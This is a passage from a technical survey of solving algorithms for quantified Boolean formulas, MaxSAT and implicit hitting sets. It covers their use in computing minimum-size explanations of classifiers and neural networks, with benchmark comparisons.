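AReQS handles exactly two blocks. Janota, Klieber and colleagues (2026), in *Solving QBF with Counterexample Guided Refinement*, removed this limit with a solver called RAReQS. (The paper dates from 2012 and appeared in an open archive in 2026.) Consider a formula "there is X such that for all Y there is Z: F". Like AReQS, RAReQS proposes values x for X. To check them, it must solve "for all Y there is Z: F(x, Y, Z)", a quantified formula with one block fewer. It does this by calling itself with the players' roles swapped. The recursion ends when only one block is left, because a SAT solver can decide the remaining formula.

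When the check produces a counterexample y, RAReQS adds a copy of F with y plugged in and with its own fresh Z variables. The copies can't share Z variables because the existential player may answer different values of Y differently. Nested calls multiply the copies, so if the outer loop makes 100 rounds and a loop inside it makes another 100, the inner abstraction can hold 10,000 copies of F. To limit this growth, RAReQS keeps the copies apart as a "multi-game", in which a player looks for one move that wins several small games at once.

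Janota and colleagues compared six solvers on 4,669 formulas from verification and planning, with a limit of 800 seconds per formula. RAReQS solved 3,868. The search-based QuBE7.2 came second with 2,916, and the expansion-based Quantor and Nenofex solved 1,462 and 1,317. The effect of careful expansion is clearest on 700 two-block formulas from robot planning, of which RAReQS solved 699, Nenofex 30 and Quantor none. RAReQS ran out of memory on only 50 of the 801 formulas it failed to solve, so memory was a smaller problem than one might expect from the theory.

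RAReQS's overall lead, however, depends heavily on the choice of benchmarks. Four large families make up 2,963 of the formulas, and RAReQS solved all but two of these. It solved 907 of the remaining 1,706, hardly more than the 870 solved by GhostQ, a search-based solver that reads circuits instead of clauses. Janota and colleagues also built a version of GhostQ that learns from counterexamples as RAReQS does, and this version solved 926 of the 1,706. In one family of 45 two-block formulas, it solved 44, and no other solver in the comparison, including RAReQS, solved any. Refinement therefore also helps when it is added to a search-based solver.

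Recursion has a cost of its own. With many blocks, checking a candidate is almost as hard as solving the original formula, and what the solver learns at one depth is lost at another. Bloem and colleagues avoid recursion by keeping two lists, one of complete assignments to the universal variables (counterexamples) and one of complete assignments to the existential variables (witnesses). For the three-block formula above, each round consists of two SAT calls:

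1. Find values x for X, and a value z_i for each recorded counterexample y_i, such that F(x, y_i, z_i) is true for all of them. If this is impossible, the formula is false.
2. Find a new y such that F(x, y, z_i) is false for every recorded z_i. If this is impossible, x is a solution.

The check in step 2 is only approximate, because a new y may defeat all the recorded answers even though an unrecorded value of Z would beat it. In that case the loop records y, finds the missing answer in the next round and may go through the same correct x several times. It still terminates, because each round adds a new counterexample and there are finitely many. Bloem and colleagues construct a family of formulas that their method solves with at most three SAT calls, while the number of calls the basic RAReQS algorithm needs grows exponentially with the number of blocks.

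In practice the two solvers performed more similarly. With ten minutes per formula, RAReQS solved 331 of the 825 formulas in the main track of the 2016 QBF evaluation, and the new solver, alejtehad, solved 322. After preprocessing, RAReQS solved 627 and alejtehad 545. Most of that gap comes from a single family with many variables and few blocks, where RAReQS solved 73 out of 100 formulas and alejtehad 12. Alejtehad was ahead on random formulas with more than four blocks. Explanation queries have few blocks, so they benefit little from the new method. With two blocks, the check is a single SAT call, and the method works essentially like the 2011 loop.

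Bloem and colleagues mention a weakness that matters more for explanations. The formula "for all x there is a y with y = x" is trivially true, but if x and y consist of n bits each, expansion methods, including RAReQS, take 2^n steps to confirm it, because they learn one answer at a time and each answer works for only one x. A classifier's auxiliary variables behave in the same way when an innermost "there is" binds them, because the input determines their values. In the rule with twenty groups of three features, joined by "or", a candidate set that fixes one whole group at 1 is clearly sufficient. But each of the other nineteen groups can be true or false, which gives 2^19 combinations of auxiliary values, about 524,000. If clauses define these variables exactly, as in the first section, the basic refinement loop has to record every combination before it can accept the candidate. If "for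 all" binds the auxiliary variables instead, AReQS accepts the candidate after one unsuccessful SAT call. The way the query is written can therefore matter more than the choice of solver.

### Refinement on clauses and subformulas

Every solver described so far refines with values of variables. But many different values can have the same effect on a formula, and a solver that works with the effects can eliminate those values together. *Solving QBF by Clause Selection* (Janota and Marques-Silva, 2015) does this for formulas in clause form. In "for all u there is e: (u or e) and (u or not e) and (not u or e)", setting u to 0 satisfies the last clause and leaves the existential player to satisfy the other two, which reduce to e and not e. In the paper's terms, u = 0 "selects" these two clauses. No value of e satisfies both, so the formula is false.

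The QESTO solver looks for a selection of clauses that no values of the existential variables can satisfy. If some values do satisfy the current selection, QESTO notes every clause they make true and learns a single clause, which requires the next selection to include at least one clause outside that set. It does not need to copy the formula or create new variables. Of 65 two-block formulas that remained after preprocessing, QESTO solved 53, AReQS 52, GhostQ 43 and the search-based DepQBF 30. QESTO and AReQS are closely related when there are only two blocks, so their similar results are unsurprising. Of 276 formulas from a general library, GhostQ solved 137, QESTO 133, RAReQS 129 and DepQBF 128.

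In *Solving QBF by Abstraction*, Hecking-Harbusch and Tentrup (2016) extended the idea from clauses to arbitrary subformulas. Their solver, QuAbS, only requires every "not" to be directly in front of a variable. Any formula can be rewritten this way without new variables and at no more than twice its length, so a formula that describes a classifier needs no auxiliary block.

QuAbS keeps one SAT problem for each quantifier block. The blocks exchange information through *interface variables*, which record the state of subformulas instead of the values of the variables inside them. In "for all x there is y: x or (not x and y)", the universal player has to set x to 0, since x = 1 makes the formula true at once. The inner block then receives only the information that "not x and y" can still become true, and sets y to 1 to make it true.

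QuAbS then uses a second SAT problem, built from the negated formula, to find which part of this information the winning answer depended on. If y = 1 and some of the information together contradict the negated formula, the rest is irrelevant. Here the answer depended only on "not x and y" still being open, so the universal player's next move must make that subformula false. Only x = 1 does so, and that move loses, so the universal player has no options left and the formula is true. In a larger formula, thousands of outer assignments may leave the same subformula open, and a single such refinement rules out all of them.

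The 2018 version of the paper reports that QuAbS won that year's QBF competition. Among the solvers that read formulas without converting them to clauses, it solved 181 within ten minutes each, ahead of cQESTO with 160, GhostQ with 157, QFUN with 139 and Qute with 116. On a set of problems about designing distributed systems, the margin over cQESTO was narrower, 195 to 189. (A later section covers how QBF solvers compare today.)

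QuAbS can also produce a certificate for its answer, which adds less than 1 per cent to its running time. For a true formula, the certificate is a set of functions that compute the existential player's moves, and for a false one, the universal player's. In a minimum-size query, a certificate is most needed when the formula is false. A SAT call can confirm that a set of k features is sufficient, but the claim that k is the minimum depends on the solver's answer that no set of at most k − 1 features is sufficient. The certificate for that answer is a circuit that takes any such set and computes an input showing that the set is insufficient, and one SAT call can check that the circuit is correct. Such circuits can be large. In Hecking-Harbusch and Tentrup's tests on four sets of synthesis problems, which ask for a correct system design, the average size ranged from about 11,000 to 91,000 gates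 per set. The checker confirmed 782 of 821 answers and ran out of time or memory on the others.

### From yes or no to the minimum

A QBF solver returns yes or no, so finding a smallest set takes several calls. The simplest way is to add the constraint "at most k selectors are true" and vary k. The search can start from k = 0 and go up until the answer is yes, start from the size of a known sufficient set and go down until it is no, or use binary search. For a hundred features, binary search needs about seven calls. Some calls are harder than others, though, because a "no" requires ruling out every set of the given size.

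In *Quantified maximum satisfiability*, Ignatiev, Janota and Marques-Silva (2015) turned this search into an optimization problem. Quantified MaxSAT takes a QBF with a hard part and a list of soft clauses, and the task is to keep as many soft clauses as possible while the QBF stays true. For a minimum-size explanation, the hard part states that the selected features are sufficient, and each feature i has the soft clause (not s_i).

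Besides the search over k, Ignatiev and colleagues adapted an ordinary MaxSAT algorithm based on *unsatisfiable cores*, which are sets of soft clauses that cannot all hold together with the hard part. The algorithm starts by requiring all the soft clauses to hold. Whenever the solver returns "false", it also returns a core, and the algorithm relaxes the clauses in this core so that one of them may fail. Each core raises the number of soft clauses allowed to fail by one, and the first "true" gives an optimal solution.

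On the toy instance, a run can go like this:

1. With all six soft clauses in force, no feature is selected. The empty set is not sufficient, so the answer is "false". A possible core is {not s1, not s3}, because a set without features 1 and 3 is never sufficient. The algorithm now permits one of these two features.
2. The candidates are now {1}, {3} and the empty set. None is sufficient, and {not s2, not s4} is a core. The algorithm permits one of features 2 and 4 as well.
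3. The solver finds {1,2}, which is sufficient. The cost is 2.

The two cores correspond to {1,3} and {2,4}, which are contrastive explanations with no feature in common, which proves that no single feature is enough. A search that increases k from 0 reaches the same conclusion by refuting k = 1 as a whole, without identifying the features responsible.

The refinement loop produces the cores with almost no extra computation. When nothing satisfies the abstraction A, the SAT solver can return the clauses it used to derive the contradiction, and the soft clauses among them form a core of the quantified problem. The soft clauses contain only selectors, so the loop stores them once instead of repeating them in every copy of the formula. Similarly, the algorithm's extra constraints on how many features to permit concern only the outer block and leave the "for all" part unchanged.

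Ignatiev and colleagues mainly applied this to finding the smallest *minimal unsatisfiable subset*, or MUS, and did not test it on classifiers. An MUS is a contradictory set of clauses that stops being contradictory if any clause is removed. A subset-minimal explanation is an MUS in which the clauses of the model and "the class is not c" are fixed, and only the statements "x_i = v_i" can be dropped. Like explanations, MUSes of the same formula can differ in size. Ignatiev and colleagues give a formula of ten clauses with exactly two MUSes, one of six clauses and one of four, and remark that a standard extraction program would normally return the larger one. Deletion search does the same when it returns {3,4,5} instead of {1,2}.

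In their experiments, the core-guided algorithm outperformed both the search over k and Digger, then a leading program written specifically to find smallest MUSes. Niskanen, Mustonen and colleagues (2022) later took up the same minimization problem for formulas that themselves contain quantifiers, in *Computing Smallest MUSes of Quantified Boolean Formulas*.

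## 2011 to 2016: implicit hitting sets, from MaxSAT to abduction

The core-guided algorithm at the end of the previous section has to solve a quantified formula for each new core. A 2011 method from MaxSAT research avoids this by using only a SAT solver and a program that computes smallest hitting sets.

### How MaxHS splits the problem

Many MaxSAT programs of the time worked through a series of yes/no questions: can all the hard clauses hold if no soft clause fails, if soft clauses of total weight 1 fail, of total weight 2, and so on? Each question puts a sum of weights into the formula. SAT solvers are bad at arithmetic, so the later questions can be much harder than the first. In 2011, Davies and Bacchus, in *Solving MAXSAT by Solving a Sequence of Simpler SAT Instances*, moved the arithmetic into a separate program. Their solver, MaxHS, keeps a list of the cores it has found and alternates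 between two steps:

1. An optimizer, such as an integer-programming solver, finds a cheapest set of soft clauses that contains at least one clause from every core on the list.
2. A SAT solver tests the formula without those soft clauses. If a satisfying assignment exists, it is an optimal solution. Otherwise the SAT solver returns a new core, and MaxHS adds it to the list.

The SAT solver only ever receives part of the original formula, and the optimizer only receives cores and weights.

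MaxHS can find a smallest contrastive explanation for the toy classifier using the MaxSAT formulation from the first section. With all six soft clauses in force, every feature has to stay at 1, which contradicts class 0. A possible core is {1,2}, since the class cannot change while features 1 and 2 keep their values. The optimizer selects feature 1 to free, but the formula is still contradictory, now with the core {3,4,5}. A smallest set that hits both cores is {1,3}, and with those two features free the SAT solver finds an input of class 0. So {1,3} is a smallest contrastive explanation, found in three SAT calls.

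Davies and Bacchus compared MaxHS with other solvers that make a series of SAT calls. On 1,150 formulas from the 2009 MaxSAT Evaluation, with 1,200 seconds for each, MaxHS solved 614, fewer than WPM2 (805), SAT4J (749) and WPM1 (709). MaxHS did best where an optimal solution violates many clauses but the individual cores are small and easy to find. It solved 17 formulas that no solver had solved in the 2009 and 2010 evaluations. One version of MaxHS solved 16 of them in 82 seconds on average, although their optimal solutions violated about 100 clauses on average.

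Varied weights did not slow MaxHS down either. Davies and Bacchus assigned random weights between 1 and k to the soft clauses of one formula about upgrading Linux packages. MaxHS took between 2 and 5 seconds for every k they tried, up to 100,000. WPM2 took 13 seconds for k = 1 and timed out for k = 16 and above.

Later versions gave the optimizer more information about the problem, and the approach began to outperform other approaches. In *Implicit Hitting Set Algorithms for Reasoning Beyond NP*, Saikko, Wallner and Järvisalo (2016) report that MaxHS and LMHS, a solver built on the same idea, took top positions in the industrial and crafted categories of the 2015 MaxSAT Evaluation.

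### Swapping the two kinds of set

MaxHS returns a smallest set of clauses to remove, whereas a minimum-size explanation is a smallest set to keep. The two are related through minimal unsatisfiable subsets (MUSes), introduced in the previous section, and *minimal correction subsets* (MCSes). An MCS of a contradictory formula is a set of clauses whose removal makes the rest satisfiable, and no proper subset of it is enough.

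For a classifier, a subset-minimal explanation is an MUS in which only the statements "x_i = v_i" are removable. An MCS is a contrastive explanation, because letting its features vary allows the class to change.

Reiter's duality holds for both pairs. For explanations, it follows from the fact that *a set X of features is sufficient exactly when it hits every contrastive explanation*. The first section showed why a sufficient set must hit them all. For the converse, suppose X is not sufficient. Then it has a counterexample, which differs from v only on features outside X. Changing those features alters the class, so some subset of them is a contrastive explanation that X does not hit.

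The sufficient sets are therefore exactly the hitting sets of the contrastive explanations, so the subset-minimal explanations are the minimal hitting sets, and the minimum-size explanations are the smallest ones. The duality also works in the other direction. A set Y contains a contrastive explanation exactly when the features outside Y are not sufficient. This happens exactly when no subset-minimal explanation lies entirely outside Y, meaning that Y hits all of them.

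MaxHS collects cores until it finds a smallest correction subset. The same method finds a smallest MUS if it collects correction subsets instead of cores.

| | MaxHS | Loop for a smallest MUS |
|---|---|---|
| Sets on the list | cores | correction subsets |
| SAT answer that adds a set | "unsatisfiable" | "satisfiable" |
| SAT answer that ends the loop | "satisfiable" | "unsatisfiable" |
| Result for a classifier | smallest contrastive explanation | minimum-size explanation |
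| Class of the yes/no version | NP | Sigma-2 |

Saikko and colleagues credit Ignatiev and others with first applying the method to smallest MUSes in 2015. The new algorithm outperformed all earlier ones for the problem, including the branch-and-bound search that Liffiton, Mneimneh and colleagues (2008) developed in *A Branch and Bound Algorithm for Extracting Smallest Minimal Unsatisfiable Subformulas*. Another option is to compute every MUS and pick the smallest. *Algorithms for Computing Minimal Unsatisfiable Subsets*, by Liffiton and Sakallah, gives a complete method for listing them, but a formula can have exponentially many. The hitting set method is called *implicit* because it computes the sets to hit one at a time, only when the current candidate fails, and never lists them all.

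The problems in the table's two columns are on different levels of the polynomial hierarchy, although the columns look symmetrical. A single SAT call can decide whether there is a correction subset with at most k clauses, and MaxHS uses a loop only because it is often faster. Niskanen and colleagues note that deciding whether there is an MUS with at most k clauses is Sigma-2-complete.

### The loop for explanations

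Applied to an instance v with class c, the loop looks like this:

```
K := empty list
repeat:
    X := a smallest set of features that hits every set in K   (optimizer)
    find an input x that agrees with v on X, with class not c  (SAT call)
    if there is none, return X
    D := the features on which x differs from v
    reduce D to a contrastive explanation Y                    (SAT calls)
    add Y to K
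```

The reduction step works like the deletion algorithm in the first section. For each feature in D, a SAT call tests whether the class can still change when that feature goes back to its value in v. If so, the algorithm permanently removes the feature from D.

In the following run on the toy instance, the SAT solver sets every free feature to 0 whenever a counterexample exists, and the reduction tries to remove features in order from 6 to 1. In round 1, D contains all six features. The reduction removes features 6, 5 and 4 because the class can still change without them. It keeps feature 3 because changing only features 1 and 2 would leave the second half of the rule intact and the class unchanged. It then removes feature 2 and keeps feature 1, which gives {1,3}.

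| Round | Candidate X | Counterexample | Reduced to | Clause for the optimizer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | {} | (0,0,0,0,0,0) | {1,3} | s1 or s3 |
| 2 | {1} | (1,0,0,0,0,0) | {2,3} | s2 or s3 |
| 3 | {3} | (0,0,1,0,0,0) | {1,4} | s1 or s4 |
| 4 | {3,4} | (0,0,1,1,0,0) | {1,5} | s1 or s5 |
| 5 | {1,3} | (1,0,1,0,0,0) | {2,4} | s2 or s4 |
| 6 | {1,2} | none | | |

After round 5, {1,2} is the only pair that hits all five sets. A pair with feature 1 must also include feature 2 to hit both {2,3} and {2,4}, and a candidate without feature 1 would need features 3, 4 and 5. The run never finds the sixth contrastive explanation, {2,5}, which isn't needed.

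A lower bound proves that the answer is optimal. Suppose X is a smallest hitting set of K and passes the test. Every set in K is a contrastive explanation, so every sufficient set hits all of K. No set smaller than X does that, so no sufficient set is smaller than X. Davies and Bacchus use the same argument for MaxHS, with unsatisfiable cores in place of contrastive explanations.

The bound is also useful before the loop finishes. K only grows, so the candidates never get smaller, and the minimum is always at least the size of the current candidate. In round 4, the loop has established that one feature is not enough. If the deletion algorithm has already returned {3,4,5}, someone who stops the run then knows that the minimum is 2 or 3.

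The loop is also guaranteed to end. Each set Y added after a candidate fails shares no feature with that candidate, whereas every earlier set shares at least one, so Y is new. Since there are finitely many contrastive explanations, a candidate must eventually pass.

Neither proof depends on the reduction step. The loop remains correct if it adds D unreduced, because every sufficient set must also hit D. However, D may be too large to be of much use. With the counterexamples in the table, D always consists of all the features outside the candidate, so hitting D only requires choosing one of those features. Each round then rules out just one candidate and its subsets. The loop must try the empty set, all six single features and, if it is unlucky, the fourteen other pairs before it tries {1,2}, for a total of 22 rounds instead of six.

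The five reductions in the table take up to 24 SAT calls, on top of the six calls that check candidates, so for six features the total is higher than it would be without reduction. Reduction is more likely to lower the total when there are more features. With 100 features and a minimum size of 5, there are about 4 million sets of up to four features to rule out, and reducing one counterexample takes at most 100 calls.

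Which contrastive explanations the loop finds also matters. In the run above, {1,3} and {2,3} share feature 3, so after two rounds a single feature still hits both. {1,3} and {2,4} are disjoint, so those two alone prove that the minimum is at least 2. MaxHS therefore begins by collecting as many disjoint cores as it can, each of which raises the lower bound. Davies and Bacchus then try to make new cores as different as possible from old ones. They found that learned clauses carried over from earlier SAT calls made the cores too similar, so MaxHS deletes these clauses before each call. It also reverses the solver's ranking of variables to push the search into another part of the formula.

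The loop can list all the subset-minimal explanations in order of size if, after finding each one, it adds a constraint that excludes every set containing it. Saikko and colleagues describe this extension for minimization problems in general. On the toy instance, the clause (not s1 or not s2) excludes {1,2} and its supersets. The optimizer might then return {1,3,4}, which fails and yields the missing contrastive explanation {2,5}. The next candidate, {3,4,5}, passes. Once the loop excludes this set and its supersets too, no remaining set hits all six contrastive explanations, so the list is complete.

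### A refinement loop without copies

The loop is closely related to the counterexample-guided algorithm of the previous section, which refines its abstraction A by adding a copy of the whole formula with the counterexample plugged in. For a minimum-size query, almost all of this copy disappears.

The formula for the query, apart from the limit on size, is

> F(s, x): if x_i = v_i wherever s_i is true, then κ(x) = c.

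Let x* be a counterexample, so that κ(x*) is not c. In F(s, x*), the "then" part no longer contains any variables and is simply false. The implication can hold only if its "if" part is false too, which means that some selected feature has a different value in x* than in v. The copy therefore reduces to one clause:

> select at least one feature on which x* differs from v.

For the counterexample in round 5, (1,0,1,0,0,0), this is (s2 or s4 or s5 or s6). Reduction shortens it to (s2 or s4).

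The same happens inside AReQS, the two-block solver from 2011. It starts from a list of clauses G and drops those that the counterexample satisfies. The counterexample is a correct run of the classifier with a class other than c, so it satisfies every clause of the model and the clause about the class. The only clauses left are "if s_i is true, then x_i = v_i" for features on which x* differs from v, and these reduce to (not s_i). At least one of them has to be false, which gives the clause above. This works because the selectors do not occur in the classifier. In other two-block formulas, the outer variables may appear throughout, and a long copy remains.

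The abstraction A is a list of sets to hit, and a solution of A is a hitting set. Each round adds one clause with at most one selector per feature, however large the classifier is, so the memory problem that refinement has in general is much less serious for these queries. The implicit hitting set method adds an optimizer. Plain refinement accepts any solution of A with at most k features and has to settle the question separately for different values of k. An optimizer always returns a smallest solution, so the search ends with the first candidate that passes. The two methods have served the same purpose in practice, since Ignatiev and Janota also offer a tool that finds smallest MUSes by counterexample-guided 2QBF solving.

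### How many rounds it takes

The number of contrastive explanations is a poor predictor of how long a run takes. The rule with twenty groups of three features has about 3.5 billion of them, each containing one feature from every group. Three are enough to prove that no explanation has fewer than three features: one made of the first feature in each group, one of the second features and one of the third. They share no features, so hitting all three takes at least three features. The loop then only has to find a candidate that consists of one complete group.

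Other classifiers offer no such shortcut. Suppose a classifier has twenty binary features and predicts class 1 whenever at least 11 of them are 1, and the instance is all ones. The smallest sufficient sets are all the sets of 11 features. Changing the class requires changing at least 10 features, so the contrastive explanations are the 184,756 sets of 10. A candidate with 10 features hits every one of these sets except the one made up of the other 10 features, and the loop can reject the candidate only by finding that set. It therefore has to collect all 184,756 contrastive explanations before it can move on to candidates of size 11, whatever counterexamples or optimizer it uses. With 40 features and a threshold of 21, the number is about 138 billion.

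This classifier is a linear model, and the greedy method from the section on hardness finds its minimum-size explanation immediately. The loop can therefore run for a long time even when the query is easy. In this example, it does so because establishing the lower bound by listing sets takes a lot of computation.

Complexity theory gives a more general reason to expect long runs on some models. Each round involves finding a small hitting set and finding a counterexample, and an NP oracle can solve both problems. If the number of rounds were always polynomial, polynomially many calls to an NP oracle would answer every minimum-size query, including those for random forests and ReLU networks. These queries are Sigma-2-complete, so the polynomial hierarchy would collapse.

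Davies and Bacchus likewise expect MaxHS to work well only when it needs few cores. Its worst case is worse than a branch-and-bound solver's, because the number of possible cores is exponential in the number of clauses. The optimizer also adds to the running time, since finding a smallest hitting set is NP-hard and the problem grows with every round. The SAT calls stay about as easy as before, and on the 17 newly solved formulas MaxHS never took more than 0.02 seconds to generate a core.

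### Abduction: AbHS against answer set programming

In 2016, Saikko and colleagues were the first to test the method on a general Sigma-2 problem with logical explanations. The problem was abduction, which they posed as finding a minimum-weight set of hypotheses that explains the observations. They first generalized the MaxHS loop. In their framework, a *core* is any set that every solution must hit. The user supplies a test for whether a candidate is a solution, and a way to extract from each failed candidate a core that it misses.

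Such a core always exists, even without monotonicity. If a minimum-weight hitting set S fails the test, its proper subsets weigh less than S and so cannot be solutions either, which means every solution must contain something outside S. The set of everything outside S is therefore a valid core, though usually a weak one. For monotone problems, the solutions are exactly the hitting sets of all the cores. Finding a minimum-size explanation of a classifier is a monotone problem, and its minimal cores are the contrastive explanations.

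Abduction is not monotone, because hypotheses can contradict each other. If "the battery is flat" explains why a car does not start, adding "the battery is new and fully charged" ruins the explanation. The algorithm AbHS therefore makes up to two SAT calls per candidate:

1. It looks for a situation in which the theory and the chosen hypotheses hold but some observation does not. If there is one, the hypotheses that are false in this situation form the new core.
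2. If there is none, it checks whether the theory and the chosen hypotheses are consistent. If they are, the candidate is an optimal explanation. If not, the new core is the set of all hypotheses outside the candidate.

A variant, AbHS+, replaces this last core with a stronger constraint. When a set of hypotheses contradicts the theory, so do all its supersets, so AbHS+ prevents the optimizer from choosing all of those hypotheses together again.

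Saikko and colleagues compared their algorithms with Clingo, a solver for answer set programming. Answer set programming is a rule-based language that can express Sigma-2 problems if it allows "or" in the conclusions of rules. They ran Clingo in its default mode and in a mode guided by unsatisfiable cores. AbHS used MiniSAT for the SAT calls and CPLEX, a commercial integer-programming solver, as the optimizer. Each of the 1,641 test problems had 5, 10 or 15 observations to explain, and the time limit was 1,800 seconds. The table gives the number of problems solved.

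| Observations | Clingo, default | Clingo, core-guided | AbHS | AbHS+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 176 | 176 | 195 | 266 |
| 10 | 130 | 121 | 126 | 198 |
| 15 | 123 | 106 | 104 | 166 |
| Total | 429 | 403 | 425 | 630 |

AbHS did about as well as Clingo, and AbHS+ did clearly better, though it still solved fewer than 40% of the problems. Its advantage over AbHS comes entirely from how it handles inconsistent candidates.

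### Hyper, and a QBF solver in the loop

Ignatiev, Morgado and Marques-Silva (2016), in *Propositional Abduction with Implicit Hitting Sets*, went further and kept inconsistent candidates from arising at all. They started from the quantified form of the problem:

There is a set S such that the theory and S hold together in at least one situation, and the observations hold in every such situation.

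The choice of S and the consistency condition both belong to the "there is" part, so one solver can handle them together. Their algorithm, Hyper, gives the optimizer the theory as well as the sets to hit, so the optimizer returns only candidates consistent with the theory. Hyper also requires the candidate to be consistent with the observations, since an explanation that entails them cannot rule them out. Each round then needs only one SAT call, to search for a counterexample. Because the optimizer must now handle logical clauses, Hyper uses a MaxSAT solver instead of an integer-programming solver.

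Davies and Bacchus had tried something similar in 2011. They restricted the hitting sets in MaxHS to sets of clauses that can all be false at the same time. This version solved 44 formulas that plain MaxHS could not, but it solved fewer overall, partly because the restriction forced them to replace CPLEX with a slower optimizer of their own.

A second version, Hyper\*, partly shortens its counterexamples. To save time, it tries to remove only a fifth of the hypotheses in each one. It also computes 100 minimal correction subsets before the first round, so that the optimizer has sets to work with from the start.

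Ignatiev and colleagues also tested QMaxHS, the most direct combination of the techniques, which is the MaxHS loop with a QBF solver, DepQBF, in place of the SAT solver. They ran all five programs on the collection from Saikko and colleagues, which they counted as 1,642 problems, again allowing 1,800 seconds for each.

| Program | Unweighted (847) | Weighted (795) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyper\* | 321 | 398 | 719 |
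| Hyper | 318 | 387 | 705 |
| AbHS+ | 245 | 389 | 634 |
| AbHS | 174 | 252 | 426 |
| QMaxHS | 0 | 0 | 0 |

QMaxHS did not solve any problems. The loop relies on many easy oracle calls, and Ignatiev and colleagues suspect that the quantified formulas were too hard for DepQBF. The experiment tested only one QBF solver, but it is a strong warning against using a general QBF solver as a component where one or two SAT calls do the same job.

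On weighted problems, Hyper\* was barely ahead of AbHS+, although it needed far fewer rounds, 69 on average compared with 229. Its lead was probably small because its MaxSAT solver lacked standard techniques for handling weights, which made each round slower. Ignatiev and colleagues name the computation of hitting sets as the main bottleneck of Hyper.

The choice of test problems affects all of these comparisons. Saikko and colleagues made the problems from MaxSAT formulas that LMHS, a hitting-set solver, could solve within five minutes. Ignatiev and colleagues point out that this selection favours AbHS and AbHS+ over Hyper, whose optimizer belongs to a different family of MaxSAT solvers. It may have put Clingo at a disadvantage for the same reason.

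### What carries over to classifiers

Neither paper tested classifiers, for which some differences between the abduction algorithms do not matter. As explained in the section on hardness, the instance v is a real input that satisfies the model, all the feature values and "the class is c" at once, so every candidate is consistent with the theory and the observation.

As a result, the second SAT call in AbHS would always return "satisfiable" and can be left out. AbHS and AbHS+ become the same algorithm, since they differ only after an inconsistent candidate. The extra clauses in Hyper's optimizer have no effect, because they only exclude candidates that cannot occur. All three algorithms become the explanation loop described above, and differ only in the optimizer and in how far each program reduces its counterexamples.

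Hyper's largest advantages over AbHS+ disappear on explanation queries for the same reason. Ignatiev and colleagues constructed two families of problems on which AbHS+ needs exponentially many rounds and Hyper does not. In the first, the number of inconsistent candidates that AbHS+ must reject doubles with each step in size. At size 8, AbHS+ took 2,242 rounds and 180 seconds, while Hyper took 35 rounds and almost no time. At size 9, AbHS+ timed out. The second family relies on candidates that contradict the observations instead of the theory. Explanation queries produce neither kind of candidate, so exponential runs on classifiers must come from the sets to hit, as they do for the rule with 11 out of 20 features.

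The optimizer works only with sets of features, so the oracle that finds counterexamples does not have to be a SAT solver. For neural networks, it can be an SMT or MILP solver, and researchers first computed minimum-size explanations of real models this way in 2019. The optimizer can be replaced just as easily, and later work on tree ensembles uses faster ones.

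## 2019 to 2026: minimum-size explanations of neural networks

In 2019, Ignatiev and colleagues tested the hitting set loop on trained neural networks. They also ran deletion search on the same predictions, so their results show how much smaller minimum-size explanations are and how much longer they take to find.

### A network as linear constraints

To look for counterexamples, the oracle needs the network in the form of constraints. For each ReLU unit, the MILP encoding splits the weighted sum t of the inputs into a positive part y, which is the unit's output, and a negative part s. A variable z, which is either 0 or 1, decides which part has to be zero:

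> t = y − s, with y ≥ 0 and s ≥ 0
>
> if z = 1, then y ≤ 0
>
> if z = 0, then s ≤ 0

One unit in the paper's worked example computes t = 2x1 − x2 − 1. On the input (2, 1), t is 2, so y = 2 and s = 0. On (0, 1), t is −2, so y = 0 and s = 2. Without z, the solver could also satisfy t = 2 with y = 5 and s = 3, which would make the unit's output 5 instead of 2.

The z variables make the problem hard for the solver, since the other constraints are linear. A network with 20 hidden units has 20 of them, and so up to about a million on/off patterns. Ignatiev and colleagues leave out the final softmax layer, which turns the outputs into probabilities, because it never changes which output is largest.

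### Twelve small datasets

The networks had a single hidden layer of 10, 15 or 20 units and were at least 92 per cent accurate. The twelve datasets were public tables with 9 to 32 features and 164 to 691 samples. The MILP oracle was CPLEX, and the SMT oracle was Yices2, chosen because it had done best among four SMT solvers in earlier trials. The MaxSAT solver RC2 computed the hitting sets. Everything ran on a laptop, and a run counted as successful only if it explained every sample in a dataset within a total of 1,800 seconds.

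With MILP, the minimum-size search succeeded on nine datasets. The table gives averages per explanation for these nine.

| Dataset | Features | Size, subset-minimal | Size, minimum | Seconds, subset-minimal | Seconds, minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| breast-cancer | 9 | 5.15 | 4.86 | 0.20 | 0.41 |
| glass | 9 | 7.82 | 7.68 | 0.15 | 0.29 |
| glass2 | 9 | 5.20 | 4.51 | 0.15 | 0.74 |
| cleve | 13 | 8.62 | 7.89 | 0.32 | 5.14 |
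| cleveland | 13 | 9.23 | 8.92 | 0.34 | 2.03 |
| heart-statlog | 13 | 8.13 | 7.09 | 0.15 | 1.01 |
| voting | 16 | 4.56 | 3.46 | 0.13 | 0.25 |
| hepatitis | 19 | 11.42 | 9.39 | 0.06 | 2.89 |
| spect | 22 | 7.31 | 6.44 | 0.07 | 0.67 |

The search failed on australian (14 features), auto (25) and backache (32), although deletion search with MILP took less than a second per sample on each. With SMT, it also failed on cleve and cleveland. The time limit of 1,800 seconds for 691 samples allowed only 2.6 seconds per sample, so a failure means that explanations took too long on average, and many individual samples may have been easy. The number of features alone does not predict failure, because three datasets in the table have more features than australian.

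### How much smaller the smallest explanation is

Ignatiev and colleagues report that subset-minimal explanations contain 60.5 per cent of the features on average and minimum-size explanations 52.6 per cent. The first average covers all twelve datasets and the second only the nine in the table, so they are not directly comparable. On those nine, the sizes in the table give 58.2 per cent for subset-minimal explanations, which reduces the gap from 7.9 percentage points to 5.6, or about 0.8 features per explanation. The gap ranges from 0.14 features on glass to 2.03 on hepatitis. Finding minimum-size explanations takes about twice as long as finding subset-minimal ones on glass and 48 times as long on hepatitis.

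In all nine datasets, the largest minimum-size explanation has as many features as the largest subset-minimal one. In seven of them, at least one sample needs every feature, so no algorithm can shorten its explanation.

Ignatiev and colleagues conclude that the overall advantage of minimum-size explanations "seems questionable", given the extra time they take. This is a fair conclusion for these datasets. Their example from the voting data, which records how members of the US Congress voted on 16 issues, supports it. They trained four networks separately and explained the same voting record with each. The subset-minimal explanations had between 3 and 5 votes, so retraining the network could change the size by more than the 1.1 votes that minimization saves on average.

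However, these datasets leave little room for a large gap. On glass, the minimum averages 7.68 out of 9 features, so deletion search cannot exceed it by much. The decision trees in the first section show that the gap can be very large when there are many features. The averages also don't show how the gap varies between samples. Finding out whether large gaps are common in practice would require minimum-size explanations for models with hundreds of features.

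### No minimum for handwritten digits

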